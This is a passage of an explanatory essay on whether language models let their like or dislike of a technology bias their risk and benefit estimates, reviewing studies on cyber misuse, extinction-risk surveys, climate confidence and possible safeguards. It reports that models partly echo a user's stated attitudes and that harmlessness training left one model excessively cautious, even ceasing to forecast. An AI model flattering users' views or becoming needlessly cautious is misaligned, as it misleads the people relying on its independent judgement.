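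In the first test, which used questions with known answers, the models had to predict how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual success rates and were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average.

The models' estimates were also fairly close to those of human experts on questions without known answers. Two human panels estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with an AI's help, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The models were further from the experts on sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, their median estimate of the rise from melting ice sheets was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts'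 120.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they also had estimates from nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. As a result, the experts expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the model did, in some cases over ten times as much.

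Lorenz and Fritz used the same nine experts as one of their comparisons, so the two studies are not fully independent. They also traced one gap to a misunderstanding. The briefing stated that 30 per cent of victims pay the ransom and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 per cent of the human median. The mistake lowers the starting figure by 70 per cent, which matches the largest gap in the other study. The match may be a coincidence, but the mistake shows that a low estimate need not reflect a favourable attitude.

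Small errors can also compound within a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If dislike of a technology raised the estimate of each factor by 15 per cent, the result would be about 1.75 times the correct figure (1.15⁴). The $80 million of harm in the analyst's example would become $140 million, even if she estimated the benefit correctly.

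In Murray and colleagues' study, the five experts simulated by the model also gave a narrower range of estimates than the nine real experts did. Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the persona shifted a first estimate by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing the model shifted it by 4.8. After the simulated experts had read a summary of the group's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Consulting five personas of one model is therefore closer to consulting one expert than a panel of five.

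Models also gave lower risk ratings than people in a simpler exercise. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a supplier and wrote its answers to 18 security questions on topics such as backups and staff training. Five models and 50 technology professionals, 21 of whom worked in information security, scored the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The models' scores averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60, although the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 across the answers.

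Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the supplier was fictional and had no true level of risk. Its answers were mostly reassuring, and the models may have taken them at face value where experienced staff were suspicious. Senior staff and specialists gave higher risk scores (3.87 on average) than the other participants (3.12). A favourable overall impression of the supplier could also have lowered all the models' scores. To test whether the models' judgments of risk and benefit were linked, the researchers would also have had to ask how useful the supplier was.

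### When many models agree

An analyst who distrusts one model might ask several, but they would probably agree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median answer was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent answered between 0 and 70 per cent.

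The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which reduces the spread, but far too little to explain this difference. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones.

This agreement is weak evidence about the true risk, because the models did not reach their answers independently. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations, and may largely be repeating an average of published opinions, adjusted by similar post-training. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. More capable models may estimate the risk more accurately, or they may only have absorbed different opinions about it.

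Simple arithmetic shows why asking more models doesn't remove a shared bias. Let each model's error be the sum of a part that all the models share, *s*, and a part of its own, *u*. The average of *n* models then has an error with variance

var(*s*) + var(*u*) / *n*

Suppose each model's estimate of harm has an error with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the errors of any two models correlate at 0.6. All the models then share 60% of the error variance, and the other 40% is specific to each model. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to $8.2 million, and averaging 241 reduces it only to $7.8 million. If the errors were independent, averaging 241 models would reduce it to about $0.6 million. Models disagree only because of their specific errors, so an analyst can't infer from close agreement that the shared error is small.

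If all the models learned the same dislike of nuclear power, their average estimate would be too high for its harms and too low for its benefits. Kauk's survey can't show whether this happens when models judge AI, because it included no questions about AI's benefits.

Models may also make public opinion look more uniform than it is. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 at least seven US federal agencies were using AI tools for work such as analysing public comments. One tool at the Department of the Interior processes millions of comments on environmental decisions. The researchers gave six models the demographic details of 978 Americans and asked them to predict each person's answers to 20 questions about climate change. The predictions varied 27.9 per cent less than the real answers.

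Summarising a comment is easier than guessing a stranger's opinion, so the agencies' tools may not have this problem. Coupling would be most harmful for comments that express mixed views. If a resident writes that a proposed nuclear plant is dangerous but that the region needs its power, a summary that records only opposition would leave officials unaware that the resident also sees a benefit. Nobody appears to have tested whether models make this error.

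### Caution and overconfidence

A model can give bad advice about a risky project even if it estimates the risk and the benefit separately and correctly. Suppose it is cautious and counts every dollar of harm as $1.30. If the analyst's project has $100 million in benefits and $80 million in harm, the model would value it at 100 − 104, a loss of $4 million, and advise against it. The analyst can correct this by applying her own weights to the two estimates, but new weights won't correct the estimates themselves if they are coupled by the model's dislike of the project.

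Post-training can produce caution of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. It put an average of $5.65 out of $10 into a gamble with a slightly positive expected return before the training, and $1.05 afterwards. When the researchers told both versions to love risk, the original invested $8.16 and the trained version invested nothing. GPT-4o, which already gave harmless, helpful and honest answers at very high rates, changed little after the same training.

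The training also affected forecasts. Both versions of Mistral read transcripts of calls between large American companies and their investors, and predicted whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to +1. The original's average forecast was 0.124 and the trained version's was 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution. However, they recorded a zero whenever the model found no relevant information, so the trained version may simply have stopped making forecasts. Its accuracy on a sentiment recognition test also fell from 70 to 17 per cent, which suggests that the training damaged its ability to interpret tone.

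More recent models vary in their caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares models' choices under baseline and altered prompts. Claude Opus 5 shifted reliably towards a guaranteed amount in four of five comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5 in three and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model is cautious just because its developers trained it to be harmless.

Some models seem more certain of climate harm than experts are. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang (2025) took statements about climate impacts from a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels its findings with levels of confidence. OpenAI's GPT models generally expressed more confidence in the statements than the IPCC did, especially when the prompt told them to answer as a climate scientist. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis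 on the same finding, adds that the models that overestimated confidence used more risk-oriented language than one model that didn't.

Confidence that an impact will occur does not measure how much damage it will do. The models may also be too confident about scientific statements in general. Adding reassuring statements of equal scientific standing would test this. If the models were too confident about those as well, the problem would be overconfidence rather than alarm. The models gave the fictional supplier lower risk scores than people did, which they would not have done if they were alarmist about every danger.

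### Safeguards

Researchers have not tested any safeguard against risk-benefit coupling in models, but they have tested several against related problems.

Asking a model about risk and benefit in separate conversations is easy, but it can't remove an evaluation that influences the answers in both. In Skagerlund and colleagues' study, asking different groups of people about risk and benefit did not weaken the inverse correlation between the average ratings. Lorenz and Fritz also point out that separate conversations make related estimates less consistent with each other.

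There is better evidence for asking precise questions. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, adding a definition of economic value removed the significant spillover into price ratings in most of the affected models. Rewording the question about ransoms had a similarly large effect. The analyst should therefore ask for deaths per unit of electricity, or dollars of damage per year, instead of a rating from 1 to 7. Units don't guarantee accuracy, since Murray and colleagues' model differed most from the experts on quantities, but they let her check an estimate of deaths against accident records.

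Hiding the technology's name should stop the model from relying on its reputation, but it can also keep the model from using what it knows about the technology. Lorenz and Fritz tested the effect of hiding names by having models predict AI agents' success rates on benchmarks where the answers were known. On two of the three benchmarks, predictions correlated at 0.97 and 0.92 with actual success rates when the models knew the names of the agents and the benchmark. Without the names, the correlations were −0.22 and −0.40. A forecaster who always guessed the average of the other agents would also get a negative correlation, because leaving out a high score lowers that average. The nameless versions gave the models little except numbers, so a full description of the technology without its name might preserve more accuracy. The analyst could run the assessment with and without the name and investigate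 any large difference, which might come from either prejudice or knowledge.

Asking how safe nuclear power is, as well as how risky, can cancel out a model's tendency to agree or to choose high numbers, but it doesn't cancel out affect. A model that dislikes nuclear power would rate its risk too high and its safety too low, and the two answers would be consistent with each other.

Telling a model to be rational, or having it reason before answering, has mixed results. Instructions to be rational reduced other biases in Bini and colleagues' experiments, and step-by-step reasoning removed most of the spillover that Cho and colleagues found. But Ouyang and colleagues' fully trained Mistral remained cautious whatever attitude to risk it was told to adopt. In Kauk's survey, letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates of existential risk, though it widened the range they considered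 plausible, mostly towards higher risk. An instruction may help when a model isn't using relevant facts it has, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

How well human review works depends on what the reviewer looks for. In Murray and colleagues' study, one cybersecurity expert checked all the model's estimates for implausible values. That check would catch a harm estimate of $800 million, but probably not the pair of 15 per cent errors in the analyst's example, because $92 million and $85 million are each plausible. Reviewers also differ from one another. In Pinto and colleagues' study, the professionals' answers had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, which was larger than the 1.66-point gap between their average and the models'. Different people could review the risk and benefit estimates, each seeing only one set, but they might still share the same opinion of the technology.

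The analyst can also calculate how much coupling would change her advice. In her example, the harm estimate alone would have to be more than 20 per cent too low to hide a net loss, or the benefit estimate alone more than 25 per cent too high. If both were wrong in the project's favour by the same proportion, about 11 per cent would be enough. She could then examine projects with small margins more closely. When she has no evidence that the errors are independent, she could use the wider standard deviation of $17.3 million.

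### The analyst's own bias

The analyst's own judgements of risk and benefit are probably coupled too, so a model with some coupling may still improve her work. Efendic and colleagues found coupling in a large sample of people, whereas moral judgements had almost no effect on some leading models' price ratings. Suppose her errors about risk and benefit correlate at −0.5 and the model's at −0.2. If all the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, using the model's estimates instead of her own would reduce the standard deviation of the error in net value from $17.3 million to $15.5 million. But the model must also be reasonably accurate, because one with no coupling and errors with a standard deviation of $13 million would raise that figure to $18.4 million.

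Advice from a model can reduce some human biases. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to policy, tested this with 3,793 British and American adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI, a second could click for advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third saw its advice by default, and a fourth saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The trial did not test the affect heuristic.

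| Bias | Effect without AI | Effect with advice shown by default |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse venue because of money already spent | 29 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| Abandoning the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Basing an estimate of daily US births on a random number | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

In each of these cases, the model could recognise a well-known error or recall a fact. It did worse when people had to choose a magazine subscription. Some participants saw an extra option that was obviously inferior to the most expensive one, a sales trick that can make the expensive option look like a bargain. The trick influenced people who saw the AI's advice but had no effect on those without AI. BIT's own tests suggest this happened because the model correctly identified the trick but still recommended the expensive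 option as the most logical choice. A model with coupled risk and benefit estimates might similarly describe the affect heuristic correctly and still give convincing reasons for a biased conclusion.

The benefits did not last after BIT removed the AI. When everyone was given new problems, the groups that had used it were no less biased than the others. Dropout may also have exaggerated the improvements, since 94 per cent of people without AI finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw advice by default, and those who stayed may have been more patient and careful.

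Models' stated attitudes partly follow the user's, so an analyst who reveals her opinion could lose the benefit of a second view. If she mentions that she opposes nuclear power, the model may repeat her bias, and she could mistake it for independent support. To guard against this, she could borrow from the Delphi method by writing down her estimates before she reads the model's and giving the model the evidence without her opinion.

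When many assessments rely on one model, they share its bias, which doesn't average out across projects. Suppose 100 analysts each assess a different nuclear project, and each has an independent error in net value with a standard deviation of $17.3 million. Some will be too favourable and others too harsh, so their average error will have a standard deviation of only about $1.7 million. If they all rely on a model that undervalues every nuclear project by $10 million, most of the individual assessments may be closer to the truth, but the average error will be $10 million. Human analysts often share opinions too, so their errors would cancel out less than in this example. Still, a government that replaced many analysts with one model could make more accurate decisions about individual projects and still build too few nuclear plants.
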